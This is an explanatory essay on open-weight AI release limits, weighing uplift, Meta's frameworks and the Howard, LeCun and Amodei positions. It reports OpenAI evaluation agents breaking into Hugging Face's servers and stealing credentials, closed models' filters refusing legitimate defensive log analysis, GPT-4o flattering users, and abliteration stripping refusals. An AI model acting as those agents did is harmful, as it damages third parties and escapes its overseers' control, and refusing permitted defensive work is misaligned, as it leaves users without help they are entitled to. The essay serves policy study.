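# Openness with a stopping point: open-weight developers who would withhold some models, and what that offers coordination

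## What open-weight release is, and what a release limit means

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers to what users type, and the finished weights hold nearly everything the model has learned. Copying them costs almost nothing, whereas training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts.

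Every developer has to decide who gets a copy of its models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on machines they control and sell access. Other developers publish their weights, and anyone can then download the model, run it and change it. Some of these developers would publish any model. Others think publishing is the right default but say they would hold back a model that, for example, gave someone serious help with a biological weapon. A release limit is a stopping point of this kind that the developer states in advance.

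### Hosted, open-weight and open source

In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. Some companies control every interaction you have with the helper, while others let you take it home and do whatever you want with it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a scale with several steps between these two. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model, as with Google's Flamingo. Next come models that people can use only through an app, such as the image generator Midjourney, and then models that other companies' software can call over the internet through an API (a programming interface). OpenAI goes a step further with GPT-5 and lets customers fine-tune it, meaning they continue its training on their own examples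 while OpenAI keeps the weights. The next step is models whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. At the open end, developers also publish the training data and code.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary at the point where the public can download the weights. Until then, a developer can update its filters, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or shut the system down, but it can do none of these things to copies that have already been downloaded.

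Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. It requires that users be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama doesn't qualify because Meta withholds the training code and attaches restrictive licence conditions.

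A licence that forbids weapons work would fail the definition because of the words "for any purpose". A developer that wants the open-source label but is worried about weapons therefore cannot put its limit in the licence and would have to leave the model unpublished. Licences are weak protection in any case. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models although Meta's terms explicitly prohibited it.

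### What a developer gives up by publishing

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list five distinctive properties of open-weight models: more people get access, they can customise the model more deeply, they can run it on their own hardware, the developer cannot withdraw it, and the developer cannot monitor or moderate its use. They trace both the benefits and the risks to these properties. This makes the release decision hard, because a developer can't get the benefits without the risks.

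A hospital or a small-language publisher can fine-tune an open model for its own needs, and so can somebody who wants a model that never refuses. One common technique, abliteration, removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. CBS News found more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main public library for open models. Ordinary users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it for something harmless. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that the practical aim is to make this expensive.

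Closed developers have part of this problem too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used fine-tuning to remove the guardrails from both the open Llama-2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, the latter through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. It argues from this that restricting weights closes one route but does not fix the underlying weakness. That is right about fine-tuning. But unlike a developer that has released its weights, a company that runs the fine-tuning on its own machines can inspect the training examples customers upload and withdraw the resulting model.

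Much of the protection around a hosted model comes from separate software that screens what users send and what comes back. A developer can publish these filters with the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave them off. For this reason, under DeepSeek's new release policy, as described in TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company turns off such service-level safeguards when it tests any model it may publish.

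Removing dangerous material from the training data gives a model protection that remains after its weights are released, because the model never learns the material and a misuser has to teach it from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this as ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may weaken useful abilities. Casper and colleagues cite studies where filtering sharply cut a model's knowledge of biological risks, but also one where attempted filtering had no effect on gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. It is also unclear whether filtering can work where the harmful skill and the useful one are nearly the same, as in hacking and defending against hackers.

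A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to monitor how people use it on their own computers. Anthropic recently disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported the accounts. It could do so because every request passes through its own systems. When someone runs an open model on a private computer, nobody else sees the requests, which is also why a firm with confidential data may prefer one. Open-weight models also helped Hugging Face investigate a 2026 break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents, after safety guardrails on advanced closed models had blocked its reverse-engineering work as if it were an attack.

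Finally, publication is permanent. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. It could publish a corrected version and ask everyone to switch. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual misusers, but determined ones will look for copies that other people have kept. Permanence can also help scientists, because closed developers regularly retire old models, making experiments on them impossible to repeat.

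An open-weight developer has to consider a model's risks before release, whereas a closed developer can release the model cautiously, watch how it is used, and correct problems.

### Uplift

The danger at issue is usually measured as uplift, which is how much a model raises someone's chance of causing a given harm compared with the tools they would otherwise use. This is narrower than whether the model contains harmful information.

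Suppose a hundred people who have never made a soufflé try one with a recipe website, and ten succeed. Another hundred get the same website plus an experienced cook on the phone, and thirty succeed. The cook's uplift is twenty percentage points, or a tripling of the success rate. The measured uplift would probably have been larger if the first group had had no recipe, and might have been zero if that group had had a different cook on the phone. A professional pastry chef would gain little from the call in any of these comparisons.

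The same holds for weapons. Kapoor and colleagues note that an open model can produce accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but that information is also on the public internet. Whether the model adds anything depends on who is asking, how far they would have got alone, and which other models they could have used. Two developers can agree about what a model can do and still disagree about its uplift if one compares it with a search engine and the other with last month's best open model.

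### Openness as a rule, as a default and as a strategy

Unconditional openness is the view that developers should release weights whatever the model can do. Its holders need not think misuse is harmless. They may think that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, an argument that also appears in the July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. (Signing that letter is not the same as holding the view: Google signed, and it keeps its strongest models closed.)

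Conditional openness is the view that developers should release models by default but withhold some. Versions of this view differ on the burden of proof. In one, developers publish a model unless tests reveal a serious danger. Özcan and colleagues favor a stricter version, in which developers openly release an advanced model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. If a model's tests are inconclusive, the first version would allow its release and the second would not.

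Under commercially contingent openness, a company publishes weights to win users or undercut a rival, and stops when selling access looks more profitable. This is not really a view about safety. Company policies do change, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that Baidu followed a closed strategy for years before it began publishing the weights of some flagship models. A company that stops publishing weights for business reasons may still cite safety, because that is the most respectable explanation available.

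Companies can also have mixed motives for restricting access to a model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) described large labs doing so out of both competitive concerns and worries about misuse. Outsiders can't see a board's motives, so a workable test has to look at what the company has committed to. That test consists mainly of three questions.

A release limit is stronger evidence of a safety motive if the developer published it, say, a year before withholding a model, when it did not yet know which of its models would reach the limit. A company that announces a safety concern on the day it withholds a model may be sincere, but a company with another motive could make the same announcement.

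A release limit has to name a danger to rule anything out, which "We will be careful about what we open" does not do. If a company says "We will not publish a model that gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon", an outsider can ask what the tests showed. An outsider can also tell that the company had some other reason for closing a model if that model comes nowhere near the danger it named.

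The hardest question to answer is whether the limit would bind even when release would be profitable, because that situation may not have arisen. A developer that withholds a model's weights and sells access through its own service has obeyed its limit, but it has also made money, so its behavior looks the same as commercial closure. Better evidence comes from cases where restraint puts the developer at a disadvantage, for instance when a competitor is gaining users by giving away a similar model. If the developer also keeps publishing its harmless models when it could earn more by withholding them, then openness really is its default.

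Passing all three questions shows that the company has a release limit and has tied it to a danger rather than to its revenue, but not that the limit is in the right place.

Closed developers invite a similar suspicion when they talk about other developers' weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* in July 2026 that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", and he called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The dangers he names are cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems. But Anthropic sells access to closed models and would lose little from restrictions on rivals' releases. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say such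 scrutiny could become regulatory capture, with safety rules that entrench the largest companies. Amodei replies that protection from competition has never been his goal. The commercial interest is a good reason to check his claims about danger independently, though it doesn't make them false.

### Kinds of limit, and why closed developers care

Developers who state a limit have drawn it in three ways. An absolute limit depends only on what the model can do. A marginal-risk limit depends on how much risk the model adds to what people can already get, so the same model might be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable the next. A tiered policy, such as the one DeepSeek published in December 2026, sorts models into bands and requires more evidence and approval in the higher ones.

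Companies that would never publish their own weights still have a stake in whether others limit what they release. Suppose the leading closed developers agreed to block some dangerous ability in every service they run. The agreement would restrain misusers only until someone published a comparable model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. On cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute found a lag of a few months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. A few months can be useful if defenders spend them patching software, but an agreement that stopped working that soon would be weak.

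Open developers also cannot solve this individually. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considered too dangerous to open. Amodei likewise concludes that testing would have to be global, with the Chinese government's participation, to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible, since preventing them is in China's interest too.

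## The case for release without a stated limit

Like Amodei, people who oppose release limits start from the difficulty of making any restraint global. Unlike him, they conclude that a careful developer gains nothing by withholding a dangerous model if another developer will publish one anyway. The blogger Scott Alexander, who describes himself as neutral, gives their slogan in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI".

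Opponents of limits argue that withholding a model prevents harm only if the people who would misuse it can't get something equivalent. They think these people usually can, by stealing weights, training a model themselves or downloading another developer's. Everyone else then loses access, including the people who defend hospitals and banks against hackers, while the hackers still have the tool. Keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe either, because intruders can break into the company that holds it and the model can go wrong in ways that outsiders can't see. If all of this is right, the public is less protected with a limit than without one.

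Whoever decides which models are too dangerous to publish also decides which rivals may compete at the top of the market. Brooks (2025) warned in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* of a "digital feudalism" in which people cannot inspect, adapt or control the digital services they use.

### Howard and LeCun

On 10 July 2023, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, set out the argument at length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He was responding to a white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards for the most advanced models, a regulator to enforce them, and perhaps licences to build such models. It also suggested that it might be prudent to keep dangerous capabilities out of open-source models until developers could deploy them safely.

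Howard argues that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can make such a tool impossible to misuse. The only way to prevent misuse is therefore to keep people away from the model and offer them a narrow service such as ChatGPT. But whoever holds the full model can fine-tune it, study its insides and use it to build better models, and so pull further ahead of everyone else. Anyone who wants power or money then has a strong reason to get the weights. Some will bribe or blackmail an employee to get them, since weights are easy to copy. Others will pay to train their own model, which Howard estimated would cost about $100 million, while even the smallest company on the Global 2000 list takes in $7 billion a year. He also thought volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train models, which would defeat any cap on computing power. He concludes that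 restriction would leave the strongest models with big companies, governments and organised crime, but not the public.

Howard gives good reasons to think that a release limit would not stop governments or large companies, but his argument is weaker about a lone amateur who wants to make a weapon. The amateur doesn't have $100 million and probably can't blackmail an engineer at OpenAI, so he gets a powerful model when a developer publishes one. Whether a release limit would stop him therefore depends on what other developers publish.

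The body of the essay makes no exception for any capability. Howard grants that some people will use open models to hurt others, and he calls open source "not a silver bullet", but he expects far more people to use the models to create and protect. Instead of limits on models, he wants liability for those who cause harm, disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and tighter security at places like chemical laboratories. He still held this view on 29 April 2024, when he wrote that regulators should focus on high-risk applications of AI and leave its development alone. The programmer Simon Willison posted the passage on his blog.

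Howard wrote that open models were improving rapidly, though they still trailed GPT-4, and the three years since have supported him. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Howard's argument for patience about models that did not yet exist has held up less well. He told regulators "We have time", citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 percent.

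Yann LeCun, the former head of AI at Meta, has made the case in public for years, though his reasons have changed. In December 2023 Business Insider reported that he had told Wired terrorists lacked the means, since they would need money, talent and 2,000 GPUs (the chips that run AI models) hidden where nobody could detect them. In February 2024 an interviewer from TIME asked him what would happen if attack were easier than defence. LeCun called much of the talk about this "complete fantasy" and cited a RAND Corporation study which, as he described it, found that current systems did not make it easier to come up with recipes for bioweapons.

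Neither answer includes an exception, but both depend on facts that can change. A study of what systems could do in early 2024 can't establish what a 2026 system can do, and using downloaded weights takes far less hardware than training them. LeCun's answer to TIME doesn't cover a model that did help.

By June 2026, he was relying on a more general claim. At the VivaTech conference, he said that language models spread knowledge and do not generate it, which makes them the successors of the printing press. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him calling anyone who would block them a "medieval obscurantist". The comparison works for a model that repeats what is in textbooks, but less well for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that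 the model can build a complete, working cyberattack tool on its own, which a book cannot do.

### The letter of July 2026

The debate widened in the summer of 2026, after Kimi K3 led some in Washington to consider restricting Chinese open models. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports that on 22 July more than 200 startups wrote to two senior US officials that a ban could create a monopoly among the AI giants. Two days later a group of much larger companies published its own letter. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding that letter and reads it as an attempt to head off a government ban.

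Nvidia's original version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that the three biggest absentees, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were the closed-model companies with most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google had both signed by 27 July. Microsoft's web page of the same title and text lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, among them Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic is not listed, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3. The Chinese companies' absence is no surprise, since the letter is about American leadership, but it means that several of the most important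 open-weight developers have not endorsed it.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that prohibition is the wrong response, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that relying only on closed models creates a few single points of failure, and that many outside researchers examining an open model will find and fix more problems than its developer would alone.

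They make fairly modest requests of policymakers. They want more computing power for startups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask lawmakers not to treat distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as theft in itself.

In the full text, the signatories never name a capability at which a developer should withhold a model. They do not mention biological weapons, and cyberattacks are the only kind of misuse they discuss. But the letter is addressed to governments and argues against a ban, so an open-weight developer with a strict release limit could sign it as easily as Google did.

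The signatories do use one phrase that counts against limits, when they ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Read strictly, that would rule out most release limits, since limits are meant to apply before the harm happens. The standard is reasonable for a product that its maker can recall, but published weights can't be recalled.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A recent attack supported the letter's argument about defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published eight days before the letter, describes an attack by automated AI agents on the company's servers. The attackers uploaded a malicious dataset that ran their code when Hugging Face's systems processed it. They then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Fortune (2026) called it one of the first real-world autonomous attacks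 of this kind.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring, then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face didn't name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines. With it they rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys in hours, though such work usually takes days. No stolen credentials or attack data had to leave the company.

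The attackers turned out to be a closed developer's models. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the incident had happened during one of its own evaluations. A closed system had failed and damaged another company, and the victim had detected the intrusion and published its account before OpenAI said publicly where the agents had come from. This is very direct confirmation of what the letter's signatories argued on that point.

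David Sacks, the White House adviser, argued more broadly that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he also cited a claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to. The claim comes from one developer who used the model, and nobody has tested it in a controlled comparison.

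The case shows less about release limits than it first seems to. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to read logs, which is a long way from inventing new attacks, and a limit that applied only to models able to invent them could have left GLM-5.2 public. A closed provider could also have solved the immediate problem by giving verified security teams a version with looser filters. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack. Hugging Face's business is AI, so it had the staff and machines to do this. Readers commenting under the disclosure wondered how a smaller firm would manage, and one replied that a modest set of machines would be enough.

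There is also some evidence that defenders can benefit from a model that its developer has not released. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. That figure comes from Anthropic, whose policy it supports. The arrangement also required Anthropic to choose who counted as a trusted defender, the kind of control the letter's signatories object to. Fasano and colleagues concede that open models like GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

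The Hugging Face attack shows that cyber defenders need strong models that will not refuse them in an emergency, and that open weights are one dependable way to get them. It doesn't show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall, because the attackers were not using an open model.

### Why biology may be different

Sharing works comparatively well in computer security because finding a flaw is most of the work for both attackers and defenders. A model that finds a flaw can help a criminal exploit it or help the software's owner fix it, and the owner can send the fix to millions of machines over the internet. Many organisations install fixes slowly, so even here the advantage to defenders is uncertain.

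In his reply, which Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, he worried that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He wrote that defending against it would take years in the best case, and pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to produce COVID-19 vaccines.

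Giving defenders the same model does not close that gap. It might help them design a vaccine sooner, but they would still have to run human trials, manufacture the vaccine and give it to hundreds of millions of people, and a better model does little to speed up the last two steps. An attacker needs to succeed only once. Hugging Face cleaned up after its attack in days by rebuilding servers and replacing passwords, but there is no comparable fix for people who have already caught a virus.

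Amodei presents this as a worry and has not shown that any current model can do what he describes. He would leave the question to mandatory testing before release. In the meantime, opponents of limits have two serious answers.

The first is Howard's, which is to secure laboratory equipment instead of restricting the model. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, he argued in 2023, then securing every such printer would be a big job, but much smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers. This works if an attacker needs equipment or suppliers that somebody can control. Amodei assumes in his scenario that the materials are widely available, and if he is right, there may be no such equipment or suppliers. The disagreement is therefore partly about laboratory practice, and biologists are better placed to settle it than either man.

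Alexander offers the other answer, which is to wait for a warning. He notes that bioterrorists have mostly been incompetent and that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He argues that AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack would probably kill a few people. Governments would then react strongly, perhaps by banning open weights. He acknowledges the main weakness of this argument, that attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that nobody may attempt one after AI gives attackers a small boost but before it gives them an enormous one.

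A second weakness of Alexander's plan is that a ban after the first attack could stop new releases but would not remove the models people had already downloaded. The plan therefore works only if those models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Alexander does not claim that open weights are safe, and he expects they probably won't last. He thinks AI safety advocates would lose their political influence by campaigning against them now, and would fail anyway.

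In the Hugging Face case, defenders used a model to analyse an attack they had already detected and could reverse. A pandemic may be neither detected early nor reversible, so the case can't show which of these views is right.

### Whether limits are a pretext

Many opponents doubt the sincerity of the people asking for limits. Sacks wrote in July 2026 that the leading closed laboratories want the government to "eliminate their open source competition". On 22 November, LeCun wrote that Amodei has been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, so that open models would become illegal and he would stay in control. LeCun compared this to the Ottoman Empire banning Arabic printing. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reproduces the post and notes that the history is more complicated, with an Arabic press at work in Aleppo by 1706. LeCun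 made a similar case in his keynote at UN Open Source Week. In *On the importance of Open Source AI*, Belshaw (2026), who published a transcript, took his point to be that exaggerated fears probably serve to get open alternatives regulated out of existence.

The record fits this charge only in part. Amodei's concern predates Kimi K3, since he warned a US Senate subcommittee about increasingly powerful open models on 25 July 2023. At the same hearing he said that open source was beneficial in most scientific fields and that the risks of the open models then available were relatively limited, which seems inconsistent with wanting to make them illegal. In July 2026 he opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese open models, although he acknowledged that it would protect US AI companies from competition. But he also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale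 distillation, both of which would slow down some of Anthropic's open-weight competitors.

The companies on the other side also have interests. Shepard (2026) observed in Fortune that open-weight models could spread AI use around the world and so increase sales of chips from firms like Nvidia.

Alexander raises a better objection, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Anthropic supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but Alexander wrote in August 2026 that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If ordinary progress takes every leading model past the limit, a policy that sounds like openness with a few exceptions would close every leading model. Fasano and colleagues published their findings on GLM-5.3 the following month, and anyone proposing a limit on hacking ability now has to explain which leading open models it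 would still allow. A limit that covers only serious help with biological weapons may face this problem later, because fewer people need a model with that ability for their ordinary work, whereas programmers need one that understands security flaws.

The charge of pretext is also weaker against an open-weight developer that limits only its own releases, because its competitors remain free to publish.

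## Withholding models that could seriously help someone build a weapon

In February 2025 Meta, whose Llama models were then among the best-known open-weight models, promised in its Frontier AI Framework not to release any model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack (Meta, 2025). The policy covered only Meta's own releases. Meta wrote it in line with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises it had signed in May 2024.

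The promise is an absolute limit, at least in outline. The developer names a harm, writes a threat scenario describing who the attackers are and what they would have to do, and works out which abilities a model would need to make the scenario feasible. It tests the model for those abilities before release and withholds the weights if the model has them.

Meta's list of harms includes the spread of known, medium-impact chemical or biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In the scenario for this harm, a small cell of such people becomes able to do complex laboratory work. The model abilities that might enable this include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty, and skill at explaining technical material to non-experts. Other scenarios cover well-resourced experts who develop a new biological weapon, and automated hacking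 and fraud.

Meta starts from the harm because models' abilities change quickly, while the outcomes worth preventing stay much the same. Most of the abilities are also harmless in themselves, since a model that knows graduate-level biology is useful to anyone studying biology. Other companies take a similar approach. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several large AI developers founded, found that the biological thresholds in companies' published policies mostly differed only slightly.

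### Meta's three levels

Meta sorts models into three levels of risk. In 2025 it gave each level a plain instruction, and in April 2026 it rewrote both the levels and the instructions.

| Level | Which models, 2025 | Response, 2025 | Which models, since April 2026 | Response, since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Develop with mitigations |
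| High | Give significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling one | Do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate | Give no significant uplift | Release | Could not substantially contribute to any scenario | Deploy |

Under the 2025 rules, only a core research team could use a high-risk model, and only a small number of experts could use a critical one.

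Meta used the phrase "uniquely enable" for the critical level, where it was deciding whether to keep training. The standard for publication was stricter, because significant uplift alone was enough to keep a model in-house. Both standards depend on a comparison with other tools, so the rule is less absolute than it looks.

Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome, and added that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. Suppose two companies separately train models that could each talk a group of amateurs through making a nerve agent. Read literally, Meta's definition covers neither model, because the attack could go ahead with the other one. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* raised this problem and asked whether a model would also fall outside the definition if a small group of human experts could design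 the weapon. Meta's wording suggests that it would.

The high level doesn't close the gap, because uplift is also measured against what is already available. Meta described an uplift study as a comparison with a control group that has textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If the existing models are already as helpful as the new one, the new one gives little uplift, and Meta could rate it moderate and publish it. A limit like this restrains the first company to build a dangerous model but not the second.

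The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model had to have every enabling ability before it counted. That is a fair criticism of the critical level, but a model that greatly helped with one key step could still have given significant uplift, which would have been enough for Meta to withhold it.

Meta also kept some discretion at its highest risk level. If a model uniquely enabled a scenario, Meta would pause and look for other barriers between the attacker and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and grade the model again, perhaps only as high risk. This is sensible risk analysis, since someone who can grow a pathogen still has much to do before they can start a pandemic. But it also means that Meta could change the limit after a model reaches it.

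### The 2026 revision

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced its 2025 policy on 7 April 2026. The announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), called the new version "more rigorous", and it is in two respects. A model now reaches the high level if it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. That standard is much easier to meet than being a factor without which the scenario would not happen.

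The second improvement is a change in what Meta compares harms against. In 2025 it considered only harms that nobody could already cause, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools. Now it asks what people could do with existing tools *but without* general-purpose AI, so a harm stays on its list even after somebody else's model has made it feasible. However, the control group in Meta's uplift studies still has existing AI models, so those studies still measure uplift relative to other AI.

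Meta's response to a dangerous model became milder. "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations", and "Stop" became "Develop with mitigations". The change is smaller than the new wording suggests, because in 2025 Meta already planned to reduce high-risk models to moderate risk, at which point it could release them.

This is reasonable for a chatbot on Meta's own servers but harder to apply to published weights. Meta recognises this and promises that, for open-weight releases, it will assume adversaries can continue the model's training. Since anyone can undo a model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning, as Casper and colleagues concluded, a strict reading would make it very hard for Meta to publish a high-risk model.

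Yet in Meta's worked example of an acceptable biological safeguard, the model must refuse or safely answer at least 80 percent of the requests on a test about biological weapons, and at least 40 percent when testers use common tricks to get around its refusals. Meta adds that it may raise these figures in riskier settings. But someone with the weights can train the refusals away, so even a score of 100 percent would be a poor measure of the danger of publishing the model.

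In 2025, outsiders could hold Meta to a simple commitment not to release high-risk models. Now they have to judge whether its mitigations are good enough. Meta has made that easier by promising a preparedness report with every frontier release, closed or open, and an update if it later opens a closed model. The update matters because Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the model's remaining risks acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's own assistant, and that finding doesn't automatically apply to weights that other people run on their own computers.

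### Zuckerberg's successive statements

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to open a model, according to Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. In a letter that July arguing for open models, he proposed starting with whether a model can facilitate more harm than information people can quickly find through Google, according to Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*. Time reported that he published the letter alongside a new Llama model, which Meta claimed was the first open model to reach the frontier.

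The Google test is stricter than "uniquely enable". A model that can patiently tutor someone and spot the mistake in a failed experiment is far more useful than a search engine, even if three other companies offer an equivalent model. If Meta had applied the test literally, it would have had to worry about a model well before that model uniquely enabled anything.

At the end of July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every domain, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". He did not name any specific ability or harm, although Meta had published a list of both less than six months earlier. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* reports that on an earnings call the same day he denied that his thinking had changed much and said that Meta had never open-sourced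 everything. That is a fair point about Meta's history, but it makes his statement useless as a release limit, because the statement would fit a decision to withhold any model for any reason.

Zuckerberg turned back toward openness on 10 August 2026, when he released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough to run on a computer with a single graphics card, along with a 14-page essay against leaving AI in the hands of a few, Reuters reports. He promised to open a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. He also promised that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to check whether releases meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Giving the board this power could be the most useful thing he has offered, since until then the company's own executives made the final decision.

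The New York Times' *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* noted that he did not say whether Meta's next, stronger model, internally called Watermelon, would be open or closed. A company with a genuine limit might well stay silent until it had the test results, but so might a company waiting to see what the model would be worth.

### Amodei's answer: test first

In a July 2026 statement, Amodei called harmless open models a public good and denied wanting to ban open models as a category. He argued that mandatory tests of open and closed models before release should show whether an open model poses an extra risk and whether its developer can reduce it, rather than deciding in advance which models should stay closed. He also welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

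He opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models partly because the people likely to misuse a model are seldom legitimate American businesses. Misuse also ranks second among his national security worries. His first is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful models, and publishing weights makes no difference to that.

Amodei did not propose a pass mark for the test or say whether it should be the same for open and closed models. Suppose an open and a closed model are equally able to explain how to culture a dangerous virus. The closed model's developer can filter answers and ban users who keep asking. If the pass mark applies to ability alone, both models fail. If it applies to the risk that remains after safeguards, the closed model may pass while the open one fails, and critics will see a rule that suits Anthropic. The second approach is still more sensible,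 because safeguards make a real difference to who can get help.

### A lower threshold for open weights

An open-weight developer has now endorsed the second approach. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out how developers should decide which weights to publish. It was written by people at Concordia AI, a social enterprise devoted to AI safety, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

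They give three main reasons. The first is that a closed developer's monitoring reduces the risk somewhat, but nobody can count on such monitoring when people use a published model.

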